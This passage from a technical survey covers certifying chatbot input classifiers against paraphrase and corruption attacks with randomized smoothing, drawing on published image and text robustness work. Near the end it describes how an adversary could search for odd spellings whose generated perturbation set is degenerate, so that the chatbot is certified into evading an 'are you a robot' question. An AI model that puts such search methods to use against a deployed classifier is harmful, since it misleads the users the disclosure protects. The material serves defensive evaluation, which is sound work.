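2. Draw 10,000 new codes and count how many outputs get the candidate label.
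3. From this count, compute a lower bound p_A on the label's true share of the votes, at 99.9% confidence.
4. If p_A is above one half, return the label with the radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise, abstain.

The radius is Cohen and colleagues' formula with p_B set to 1 − p_A, the largest value it could have.

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. If all 10,000 outputs get the same label, the lower bound is

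p_A = 0.001^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.99931,

and Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 3.20. With σ = 0.84, the radius is therefore 2.7. Wong and Kolter chose their noise levels by running this calculation backwards from the radii they wanted to reach. Extra samples help slowly, since a million unanimous votes raise the limit only from 3.20σ to 4.35σ.

The theorem holds for any function of the code, so it still applies when the output is a sentence, which changes in jumps as the code varies. It guarantees only the smoothed prediction, which at a shift δ is the majority vote over codes centred on δ. The classifier may still be wrong about the single sentence that δ itself decodes to.

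Suppose a filter rejects 10% of the outputs and the classifier labels the rest correctly. If the developer leaves the rejected outputs out of the total, the codes behind the vote no longer follow a Gaussian, so the formula doesn't apply. Keeping them in the total limits p_A to 0.9, which limits the radius to 1.28σ if the runner-up label is assumed to get all the remaining votes. Bounding the runner-up label separately raises the radius to about 2.2σ.

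### Certified results for corruptions and lighting

The table gives Wong and Kolter's results for the CIFAR10 corruptions, in percent. The last three columns give the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least 2.7, 3.9 or 10.2.

| Noise level | Clean | 12 corruptions | Unseen corruptions | R = 2.7 | R = 3.9 | R = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
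| σ = 0.84 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 84.2 | 34.7 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.22 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.9 | 66.1 | 15.3 | 0 |
| σ = 3.19 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 65.0 | 86.7 | 39.4 | 0 |

Each noise level reaches its largest radius only when all 10,000 outputs receive the same label, because a single different label shortens the radius by almost 3%. The 34.7% in the first row is therefore the share of images for which all 10,000 outputs received the correct label. At σ = 3.19 there were no such images, so the certified share at radius 10.2 is zero.

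The certified share of 86.7% at radius 2.7 with σ = 3.19 looks wrong because it exactly matches the accuracy on clean images. That would mean every correctly classified image got at least 80% of the votes, although fewer than half of them reached the 89% needed for radius 3.9. It may be a copying error, so the 66.1% at σ = 1.22 is a safer figure to quote for radius 2.7.

A certified share of 66.1% also sounds better than it is, because only a quarter of the corrupted copies have mean codes within 2.7 of the centre. A more useful number would be the share of held-out pairs whose code lies within the certified radius of their own image. We can estimate a lower limit for σ = 1.22. Another quarter of the codes lie between 2.7 and 3.9, so if the norms don't depend on the image, the share is at least

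0.25 × 0.661 + 0.25 × 0.153 ≈ 0.20.

About a fifth of the real corruptions then fall inside a certified region, and those are mostly blur and compression.

For the lighting photographs, Wong and Kolter used σ = 6.90, and calculated that this would allow a radius of up to 17. With that σ, 1,000 unanimous votes give the same radius at 99.9% confidence. The smoothed model labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under varied lighting, compared with 41.7% for adversarial training. It certified 12.4% of pixels at the median radius of 7.35. If each pixel's certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, an image of 125 by 187 pixels could contain up to 23 wrong certificates on average.

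### Noise that leaves the ball

Wong and Kolter suggest that the failure at 10.2 may be a limitation of the certification procedure. They put the norm of the noise at about 23 for σ = 3.19, close to the edge of their ball of radius 28. But Gaussian noise in k dimensions has a norm of about σ√k, and the latent space has about 500 dimensions, so a norm of 23 fits σ = 1. At σ = 3.19 the norm is about 71, and practically every code in the vote is far outside the ball. At σ = 1.22 the norm is about 27, and roughly one code in five falls outside. For lighting, with 256 dimensions and σ = 6.90, the norm is about 110, while the ball's radius is 17.

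The certificates are still valid, because the theorem doesn't require the decoder's outputs to be realistic. However, the decoder was trained on few or no codes at these distances, so the classifier votes on images that may not resemble any real corruption. This may be why accuracy on the unseen corruptions drops from 84% to 65% at the highest noise level.

Cutting the noise off at the edge of the ball would not help, since the formula needs Gaussian noise. The developer can instead keep σ√k below the ball's radius ε. With 10,000 samples, the largest possible certified radius is then about

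3.2 × ε / √k.

For the CIFAR10 generator this is 4.0, or 14% of the ball's radius. The figure would be about 10% for Gupta and colleagues' paraphraser, which has 1,100 latent dimensions, and 80% with 16 dimensions. A text generator built for certification should therefore have the smallest latent code that doesn't lose too many rewordings.

### The certificate holds x fixed

During certification, the generator always receives the original input x. The proof covers the majority label of

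h( g(δ + u, x) )

for every shift δ shorter than R, where u is the noise and h the classifier. A deployed system doesn't have x. It receives the altered input x′ = g(δ, x), adds its own noise, and takes the majority label of

h( g(u, x′) ).

In ordinary pixel smoothing the two computations are identical, because adding noise to x + δ is the same as adding δ plus noise to x. They differ with a learned generator because, if x′ is a foggy photograph, the generator computes a new centre and scale from x′ and then corrupts the photograph a second time.

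The earlier example with points on a line shows that the two votes can disagree. The generator again moves x by σ(x)·u, now with σ(0) = 1 and σ(1.5) = 0.25. The classifier is wrong only between 1.25 and 1.75, and the smoothing noise has standard deviation 1. At x = 0, about 93.4% of the noisy outputs get the correct label, so the certified radius is 1.51. The point x′ = 1.5 is at a latent distance of 1.5, so the certificate appears to cover it. But when the system receives x′, the outputs have a standard deviation of only 0.25 around 1.5. About 68% of them land where the classifier is wrong, so the system returns the wrong label.

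The latent certificate applies directly only if an adversary chooses the shift while the system still has the original input, as it might in a simulation. A chatbot receives only the user's wording, so the certificate does not apply to it directly.

### When a certificate transfers

The guarantee carries over to x′ if two changes in a row always equal one change of the same kind. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, call a transformation φ resolvable if for every parameter α there is a function γ_α with

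φ( φ(x, α), β ) = φ( x, γ_α(β) )

for every input x and parameter β. They also require γ_α to be smooth and never to map two parameters to the same value. If this holds, the vote at x′ = φ(x, α) is a vote at x with a different distribution of noise, γ_α(β) instead of β. Comparing the two distributions then shows which values of α cannot change the majority.

Gaussian blur is the simplest case. When α is the squared width of the blur, blurring by α and then by β is the same as blurring once by α + β. Brightness changes also add up. A combined change of brightness and contrast is also resolvable, but its parameters don't simply add, so Li and colleagues derive a separate bound for it.

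Rotation is not resolvable, because the computer interpolates between pixels each time it turns an image, so two rotations of 15 degrees give a slightly different picture from one of 30. Li and colleagues handle this by certifying many sampled angles against pixel noise and proving that every angle in between gives an image close enough to a sampled one. On ImageNet, they certified 30.4% of images against any rotation of up to 30 degrees either way. Sampling is practical for a single angle, but the number of samples needed to cover a ball of latent codes grows exponentially with the dimension.

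*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) extends these methods with a numerical procedure that certifies combinations of changes, but each change must still be resolvable.

Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, drop the requirement. They train a network to imitate the transformation in the form

H( F₁(θ) + F₂(x) ),

where θ is the severity of the change and F₁, F₂ and H are smaller networks. They add noise of standard deviation σ₁ to θ, and further noise of standard deviation σ₂ to the sum inside the brackets. The certified radius is

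R = ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ) / 2M, where M is the largest value of √( 1/σ₁² + J²/σ₂² ).

J measures how far the change is from composing by addition. If J is zero, R is the ordinary radius for noise σ₁. With σ₁ = 0.5 and σ₂ = 0.1, a J of 0.2 shortens the radius by 29% and a J of 1 by 80%. A further correction accounts for the imitation error.

On CIFAR10, Hao and colleagues certified 39.7% of images against rotational blur, 25.0% against defocus blur, 44.6% against zoom blur and 45.3% against pixelation, each up to a set severity. None of the earlier methods they compared could certify any of these changes. The bound seems fairly tight, since accuracy under a defocus blur attack was 25.5%, only 0.5 points above the certified figure.

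### Why paraphrasers do not compose

These experiments all use images, so the case against composition for paraphrasers rests on how the generators work. Suppose one latent code turns "Are you a robot?" into "Am I speaking with a person?", and another usually replaces "robot" with "machine". The new question contains no "robot" to replace, so the second code's effect depends on the current wording and not only on the two codes. Two steps may also produce a paraphrase that one step can't. A generator might turn "Are you a robot?" into "Are you flesh and blood?" and then into "Do you have a body?", even if no code turns the first question directly into the last.

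Training on pairs doesn't encourage composition either, because each pair contains a single rewording. Wang and colleagues found that chains of repeated rewordings settled into two-step cycles, whereas rewordings that added up like blur would have kept moving the text away from the original. This is indirect evidence against composition, since they used prompted language models without latent codes.

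GSmooth doesn't transfer easily to text. Its training needs a known severity for each example, which paraphrase pairs lack. J is calculated from derivatives of the transformed output, which don't exist where a sentence jumps from one wording to another. The correction for imitation error uses a distance between images, and sentences have no equivalent distance that would limit how much a classifier's answer can change. Training a paraphraser on triples of rewordings could make its rewordings compose more often, but a certificate needs a bound for every case where they don't.

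### Bounding the failure rate over sampled rewordings

A developer can sample rewordings from a prompted language model, even though it has no latent code to shift, and bound how often the classifier fails on them. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for such guarantees. A Lumos program describes how to draw a random prompt, optionally using a tool to reword it, and how to judge the response. Lumos then runs many independent trials and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a success rate.

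The arithmetic is the same as for 300 held-out pairs without a miss. If the classifier is right on 1,000 of 1,000 sampled rewordings, its true success rate is at least 0.05^(1/1000), or about 99.7%, with 95% confidence. (The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is 99.6%.) This bound is also only an average, so it does not exclude a bad rewording that an adversary could choose. Suppose the model writes "Are you flesh and blood?" once in 500 samples and the classifier always gets it wrong. The chance that 1,000 samples never include it is

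0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 13.5%.

A user who knows about the weakness can type that question every time.

A lower bound on the failure rate can be more informative, because a single high one is enough to show that a system is unsafe for a given use. Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95% confidence that Qwen3-4B, a small language model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses under adversarial prompts.

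The bound requires independent samples from a fixed distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require every tool to start afresh on each trial and never to change. If a developer asks a model for 1,000 different rewordings in one response, the samples aren't independent, because each rewording depends on the earlier ones. A provider that updates the model halfway through the test changes the distribution.

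Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical guarantees are the strongest available for deployed language-model systems. A saved list is an exception, because the developer can check every rewording on it.

### Carrying a majority from one wording to another

Sampled rewordings can also support a guarantee for a particular x′. The system rewords each message at random, classifies the rewordings and returns the majority label. P_x is the distribution of rewordings of x, and V_x(c) is the share of them that the classifier labels c. When the user sends x′, the system draws from P_x′, so comparing x with x′ doesn't require rewordings to compose.

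The total variation distance d between the two distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of sentences. It can be calculated as

d = 1 − Σ_w min( P_x(w), P_x′(w) ),

where the sum over all sentences w is the overlap of the two distributions. The sentences that the classifier labels c are one such set, so

| V_x′(c) − V_x(c) | ≤ d

for every label c. Moving from x to x′ can take at most d from the winning label y and add at most d to any rival. The majority therefore stays the same if

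V_x(y) − V_x(c) > 2d for every other label c.

With two labels, this means V_x(y) must exceed one half plus d. Suppose 96% of the rewordings of "Are you a robot?" get the right label. If the rewordings of "Am I talking to a machine?" overlap with them by 70%, then d is 0.3 and the right label still gets at least 66% of the votes. If the overlap is 40%, that lower bound falls to 36%, which is too low to guarantee that the right label wins.

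*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applies this argument to synonyms. Each word has a list of synonyms that the adversary may substitute, and a usually larger list from which the system draws random replacements. A word and its synonyms have replacement lists of the same size, and the system draws uniformly and independently at each position. The overlap for a whole sentence is then the product of the overlaps for its words. For each word, *SAFER* uses the lowest overlap with any of its synonyms, so the bound covers every possible substitution at once. Ye and colleagues also prove that the bound can't be improved without knowing more about the classifier than its vote shares.

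The product shrinks quickly as the number of replaceable words grows. With ten replaceable words that each overlap by 95%, d is about 0.40 and a two-label classifier needs just over 90% of the votes. With 20 such words, d is 0.64 and even a unanimous vote isn't enough.

SAFER can still certify long movie reviews because of how it builds the replacement lists. It links words through chains of synonyms and gives each word its 100 nearest linked words. If a group of linked words has fewer than 100 members, they all get the same list, so the overlap is 1 and swapping one for another doesn't change the vote. For these words the method works much like Jones and colleagues' encodings, which give linked words the same code.

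The maximum list size K controls a trade-off between overlap and accuracy. The table shows Ye and colleagues' results, in percent, for a small convolutional network on movie reviews.

| K | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 |
| 1,000 | 67.54 | 65.13 |

Longer lists overlap more, so certified accuracy gets closer to ordinary accuracy. But with lists of 1,000 words, the replacements damage the text so much that both are low. Certified accuracy was 87.35% with BERT, which interval bounds could not handle. On Amazon reviews, the convolutional network reached only 24.92%, still above the 14.00% for Jia and colleagues' method.

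### Measuring the overlap of a paraphraser

For whole-sentence rewordings, there are no word lists to multiply. If the language model's probabilities are available, the developer can estimate the overlap by drawing rewordings w from P_x and averaging

min( 1, P_x′(w) / P_x(w) ).

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sample averages, 10,000 samples are enough to estimate the overlap to within 0.019 with 99.9% confidence.

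This handles one x′ at a time. For a saved list of rewordings, running the vote on each one would be simpler. The overlap is more useful when the classifier changes often, because it depends only on the paraphraser, so the developer can reuse it for each new version of the classifier. To cover every x′ in a large set, the developer would need a limit on d over the whole set, like the one SAFER gets from its word lists.

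A varied paraphraser makes the certificate harder to obtain. If x and x′ each have 10,000 equally likely rewordings and share 1,000 of them, the overlap is 10% and d is 0.9, even if all the rewordings are perfect. A model that turns every version of the question into the same few sentences gives a much higher overlap. Removing capitals and punctuation before classification can raise the overlap and cannot lower it. Xin and colleagues assume that all rewordings of a question share one distribution, so d would be 0 and any majority label for x would also be the majority label for x′.

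The total variation bound also doesn't use the shape of the noise. For Gaussian noise, two labels and a 90% vote, it gives a radius of 1.05σ, while Cohen and colleagues' formula gives 1.28σ. Even for a unanimous vote, the total variation radius can't exceed 1.35σ.

Like any certificate, this one can guarantee a wrong answer. If the paraphraser tends to drop "nice", the rewordings of "Are you a nice robot?" and "Are you a robot?" overlap heavily, so the system has to give both questions the same label, even if the correct labels differ.

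### Proving every member without sampling

Wu and colleagues' deterministic method avoids the transfer problem. It proves that the classifier itself gives the right label to g(z, x) for every code z in the ball, so the guarantee holds when the system receives one of those outputs and classifies it directly. The generator's last layer makes this difficult because it has 3,072 curved functions for a CIFAR10 image. The verifier first bounds each curve with straight lines, then uses bounds made of two straight pieces to exclude spurious counterexamples. In one fog experiment, these refinements raised the average radius it could prove from 0.273 to 0.287. A paraphraser that chooses one word after another from a large vocabulary would be far harder to encode. Proofs also depend on the verification software. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix,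 Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that the competition version of Marabou, the verifier that Wu and colleagues build on, could give unsound results on one group of networks.

### Writing down what a certificate covers

To interpret "certified at radius 2.7", a reader also needs to know which generator the radius belongs to, which input the system receives, and whether the result applies to a vote, a single prediction or an average over samples. Coverage and validity figures should come from the certified region, because a test over the full ball may include many rewordings beyond the certified radius.

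A developer could use this template:

> With confidence [level], [the exact system, including any generator, prompt, settings and filter] returns [label] for [every member, or at least a stated share of random samples] of [the set built from input x] when the system receives [x itself, or the altered input]. This set contained [number] of [number] held-out rewordings from [source], and [number] of [number] audited members kept the label.

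For the chatbot, with invented numbers, a completed version might read:

> When generator 2 receives the exact question "Are you a robot?", the majority vote of classifier 3 over its outputs remains "question about identity" for every latent shift shorter than 2.7 from that question, with 99.9% confidence. The ball of radius 2.7 contained 41 of 300 held-out rewordings from new crowd workers, and 288 of 300 audited members of the ball kept the label.

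## Inputs unlike the generator's training data

The question "Are you a robot?" is much like those in the training pairs, but users also send messages like "yo u a robit fr". A developer who certifies each message as it arrives needs a perturbation set around that one too. Unlike a norm ball, which has the same shape around every input, a learned set depends on the input x through the generator, so an unfamiliar x can change the threat model without warning.

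To keep training stable, Wong and Kolter restrict the prior network's variance in their generator for corrupted photographs to between 0.001 and 10. Its standard deviation, and with it the range of codes inside the ball, can therefore differ by a factor of up to 100 in each coordinate from one image to another. Training does not control what the prior network computes for an input unlike the training data, so the range could change by that much for such an input.

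### How the set fails

Researchers use the term "domain shift" for a model's loss of quality on unfamiliar data. *Learning to Adapt to Low-Resource Paraphrase Generation* (2024) attributes it to differences in writing style or form between the training text and the new text. In *Decomposable Neural Paraphrase Generation* (2019), Li, Jiang and colleagues measured it on questions from two sites, Quora and WikiAnswers. A transformer that could copy words from its input scored 24.77 BLEU on Quora when they trained it on Quora, but 8.15 when they trained it on WikiAnswers. On WikiAnswers, it scored 37.88 when they trained it on WikiAnswers and 29.22 when they trained it on Quora. Some of this loss may only reflect different habits of phrasing on the two sites, but many of the example outputs in the paper are clearly wrong.

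The simplest failure is copying the input, as when one comparison model returned "how do you eat potato salad?" unchanged. If nearly every latent code returns x, the set contains little besides x, and the certificate is easy to get but guarantees almost nothing. This resembles posterior collapse, except that it affects only some inputs, so an average over familiar questions can hide it. Automatic scores can hide it too. *Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models* (2020) notes that repeating the input often scores about as well as rewording it. The same paper found that one paraphraser trained on Quora did much worse on translated text while another still did well, so developers have to test their own model.

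A generator can also rewrite x into the language of its training data. In *A task in a suit and a tie*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2018) trained a transformer on image captions and then gave it Wikipedia sentences. A sentence about two people and a wish-granting paw and another about democracy and conscience both became a "photograph of a man in a suit and tie". The phrase "in a suit and tie" ranks 345th among more than 21 million five-word sequences in their data, so the model apparently defaulted to common phrases. Even when the inputs were captions from a different collection, raters accepted only 28% of the best model's outputs as descriptions of the image, compared with 78% of the collection's own captions.

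Current language models make subtler changes. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) tested them on modernising the spelling of Early Modern English. In the best run, the model changed "Iuppyter" to "Jupiter", although the prompt told it to leave proper names alone. A model that also standardises slang might turn "yo u a robit fr" into "Are you really a robot?" That is a good rewording, but a set entirely in standard English leaves out x and other slang versions of it. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) warns that normalising text can remove dialect features that matter for a task.

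Generators can also lose rare words, names and numbers. In Li and colleagues' examples, "who is the best hollywood actor?" lost "hollywood", and "use of monggo seed?" became just a question mark. They address this by copying rare phrases and rewording only the sentence around them, which raised their model's score on Quora from 10.00 to 16.98. They acknowledge that this makes the outputs vary less. For the chatbot, copying might keep "robit" in every rewording, so the set would never include "machine".

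A prompted language model may answer the message or refuse the request instead of rewording it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies the wording of refusals, and one of its categories is statements about the model's role, identity or non-human status. A developer can usually screen for such phrases, but this is harder when the message is a question about identity. A similarity filter may accept "I'm an AI, so I can't help with that" because it is on the same topic as the question.

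The evidence on how often this happens is indirect. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna for five rewordings of each sentence. If they used the same sentences as for their letter edits, they received 94% of the requested rewordings for medical queries but only 22% for the non-medical queries in the same dataset, and in the chatbot data, 85% for positive messages and 59% for negative ones. They don't explain the gaps. Vicuna may have refused some requests or answered the sentences instead of rewording them, but the online service may also have failed, as it did in another of their experiments, where about 40% of the replies were empty.

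### New inputs and new kinds of variation

A familiar input can also change in an unfamiliar way. For example, a user might replace the last word of "Are you a robot?" with an emoji, a change that may never appear in the training pairs. Wong and Kolter's image experiments include mild tests of both new variations and new inputs.

The new variations were Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The table shows percent accuracy on these and on the 12 corruptions in the training data. AugMix is a method that trains on mixtures of general-purpose image edits and uses none of the corrupted photographs.

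| Method | 12 corruptions | Unseen corruptions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training over the learned set | 90.3 | 89.9 | −0.4 |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.84 | 92.5 | 84.2 | −8.3 |
| Smoothing, σ = 1.22 | 92.6 | 83.9 | −8.7 |
| Smoothing, σ = 3.19 | 84.7 | 65.0 | −19.7 |
| AugMix | 68.8 | 82.9 | +14.1 |

Adversarial training loses almost nothing on the unseen corruptions, while smoothing loses more as the noise grows. AugMix's results suggest that the unseen corruptions are easier than the other 12. On the unseen corruptions, smoothing with the lowest noise beats AugMix by only 1.3 points, and smoothing with the highest noise does 18 points worse.

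The unseen corruptions are also not very different from the ones in the training data. Gaussian blur looks much like defocus blur, which the training data includes, so the 89.9% accuracy is encouraging mainly for corruptions similar to the trained ones. Accuracy doesn't show whether the learned set contains the unseen corruptions, and Wong and Kolter don't report an approximation error for them, so we can't tell whether a certificate would cover any of them.

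The lighting generator did well on held-out scenes, but those scenes come from the same dataset and have the same 25 lighting conditions as the training scenes. The equivalent test for text would use held-out questions from the training corpus rather than text messages or questions by people writing in a second language.

### An adversary who chooses x

When a chatbot certifies messages as they arrive, the user chooses x itself, not just a member of S(x), and the system builds S(x) around it. Someone who wants the chatbot to evade the question can therefore look for a message whose set is very small or in the wrong place.

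Suppose the classifier mislabels "yo u a robit fr" as small talk. If the generator copies the message, all 10,000 votes are for small talk, and the wrong answer gets the largest possible certified radius. If the generator wrongly changes "robit" to "rabbit", the vote may be just as unanimous. The smoothing algorithm would not abstain with such a clear majority.

The search can be cheap. If 1% of odd spellings have such a set, the chance of finding at least one in 300 attempts is

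1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The attacker doesn't need access to the generator, because the chatbot's replies show which attempts worked.

### Noise that depends on the input

Changing the set with the input also affects the mathematics of smoothing. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, study a classifier that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ(x) that varies with x. Varying the noise is reasonable because inputs far from a decision boundary can tolerate more of it than inputs near one. But Cohen and colleagues' formula for the certified radius assumes the same noise at x and at the altered input x′. Súkeník and colleagues show that several earlier methods chose the noise separately for each test input without a valid proof of their certificates.

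The problem can arise even when x and x′ are almost identical. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a norm of about 27.7, while noise with σ = 0.45 has a norm of about 24.9. Each norm typically varies by only about 0.35, so the two distributions of noisy images hardly overlap. A classifier could be right on nearly all images from one distribution and wrong on nearly all from the other.

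Súkeník and colleagues turn this into a limit on how much the noise may differ. Let N be the number of dimensions, p_A the top label's share of the vote at x, and q = σ(x′)²/σ(x)², with less noise at x′ than at x. No certificate based only on the vote at x can cover x′ if

log q + 1 − q < 2 log(1 − p_A) / N.

For CIFAR10 and p_A = 0.999, a certificate requires the noise at x′ to be at least 95.3% of the noise at x. A similar limit applies when the noise is higher at x′ than at x. Meeting these limits isn't enough, because the two noise levels have to be even closer when x′ is further from x.

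To get valid certificates, they require that

| log σ(x) − log σ(x′) | ≤ r‖x − x′‖

for a small constant r. This bounds the noise at every distance from x, so they can compute a radius that holds for the worst allowed noise. In their experiments r was 0.01 or 0.02, which lets the noise change by only 1% or 2% over a distance of 1. Compared with constant noise, this certified more images at low noise levels but generally fewer at higher ones.

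These results don't apply directly to a paraphraser, because it doesn't add Gaussian noise to the message, but they apply to a simplified generator whose output depends on x only through the centre and scale of the latent code, with the same scale in every coordinate. N is then the latent dimension. With 500 dimensions and p_A = 0.999, the scale at x′ must be at least about 88% of the scale at x. With 16 dimensions, it can fall to 43%. Wong and Kolter's restriction on the variance would let it fall to 1%.

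Noise can reasonably depend on the input. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes an argument by Anderson and Sojoudi that good smoothing must follow the distribution of the data, which requires noise that depends on the input and has a non-zero mean. A learned generator can provide both, but the proof must then compare the noise at x with the noise at x′.

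The overlap bound for sampled rewordings makes that comparison. Standardising slang can even help, because if "yo u a robit fr" and "Are you a robot?" lead to mostly the same rewordings, the majority label carries over from one to the other, even if neither set of rewordings contains the slang message. But if the paraphraser replaces "robit" with "rabbit", the two distributions barely overlap and the bound guarantees nothing.

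### When to abstain

A developer can check each message before trusting its certificate. The developer should compare the results with those for familiar messages of similar length, because some language models produce few distinct rewordings of any question, even a familiar one.

1. **Is x near its own set?** Search for x among the outputs, or compute the probability that the generator gives it. Check that names, numbers and rare words survive in most outputs.
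2. **How many distinct outputs appear?** Draw 1,000 samples and count the different sentences.
3. **Do rewordings of the rewordings return to x?** Reword a sample of the outputs and compare the results with the original message.
4. **Do the outputs keep the label?** Have a separate model or a person judge a few of them.

The third check has to compare against x itself, because the cycles Wang and colleagues found can return to earlier rewordings without ever returning to the original.

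The table shows what the developer might find for "yo u a robit fr". The numbers are invented, and the first row gives normal values for comparison.

| What the generator does | Typical output | Distinct outputs in 1,000 | Second rewordings close to x | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords the familiar "Are you a robot?" | "Are you a machine?" | 150 | 30% | Certify |
| Copies the slang message | "yo u a robit fr" | 3 | 99% | Abstain |
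| Standardises it | "Are you really a robot?" | 120 | 0% | Correct the spelling, then certify |
| Misreads it | "Are you really a rabbit?" | 110 | 0% | Abstain |
| Answers it | "Yes, I'm an AI" | 40 | 0% | Abstain |

A generator that copies its input fails only the count of distinct outputs, so a high rate of return is not reassuring by itself. Standardising a question and misreading it produce almost the same numbers, and only the label check distinguishes them. If the generator standardises the question, the developer can pass the corrected version to both the generator and the classifier. The certificate then covers rewordings of the corrected question, but not the correction itself.

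Strict cut-offs can reject many familiar messages. If each of the four checks rejects the most extreme 5% of them, together they may reject up to 20%. If each rejects only 1%, the total is at most 4%. The checks can reuse the samples from the vote, because withholding a certificate never makes a false certificate more likely.

The system also needs a default for messages that fail the checks. The chatbot can disclose that it is a machine, while a medical service might pass the message to a person. Abstention weakens the guarantee, since an altered message may fail the checks even if the original passed. The certificate then guarantees only that the system won't return a different label, not that it will return the right one.

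Someone who knows the checks can still search for a message that passes all of them but has a misplaced perturbation set. The developer should have testers try this before release, starting with slang and spellings from people who wrote none of the training pairs.
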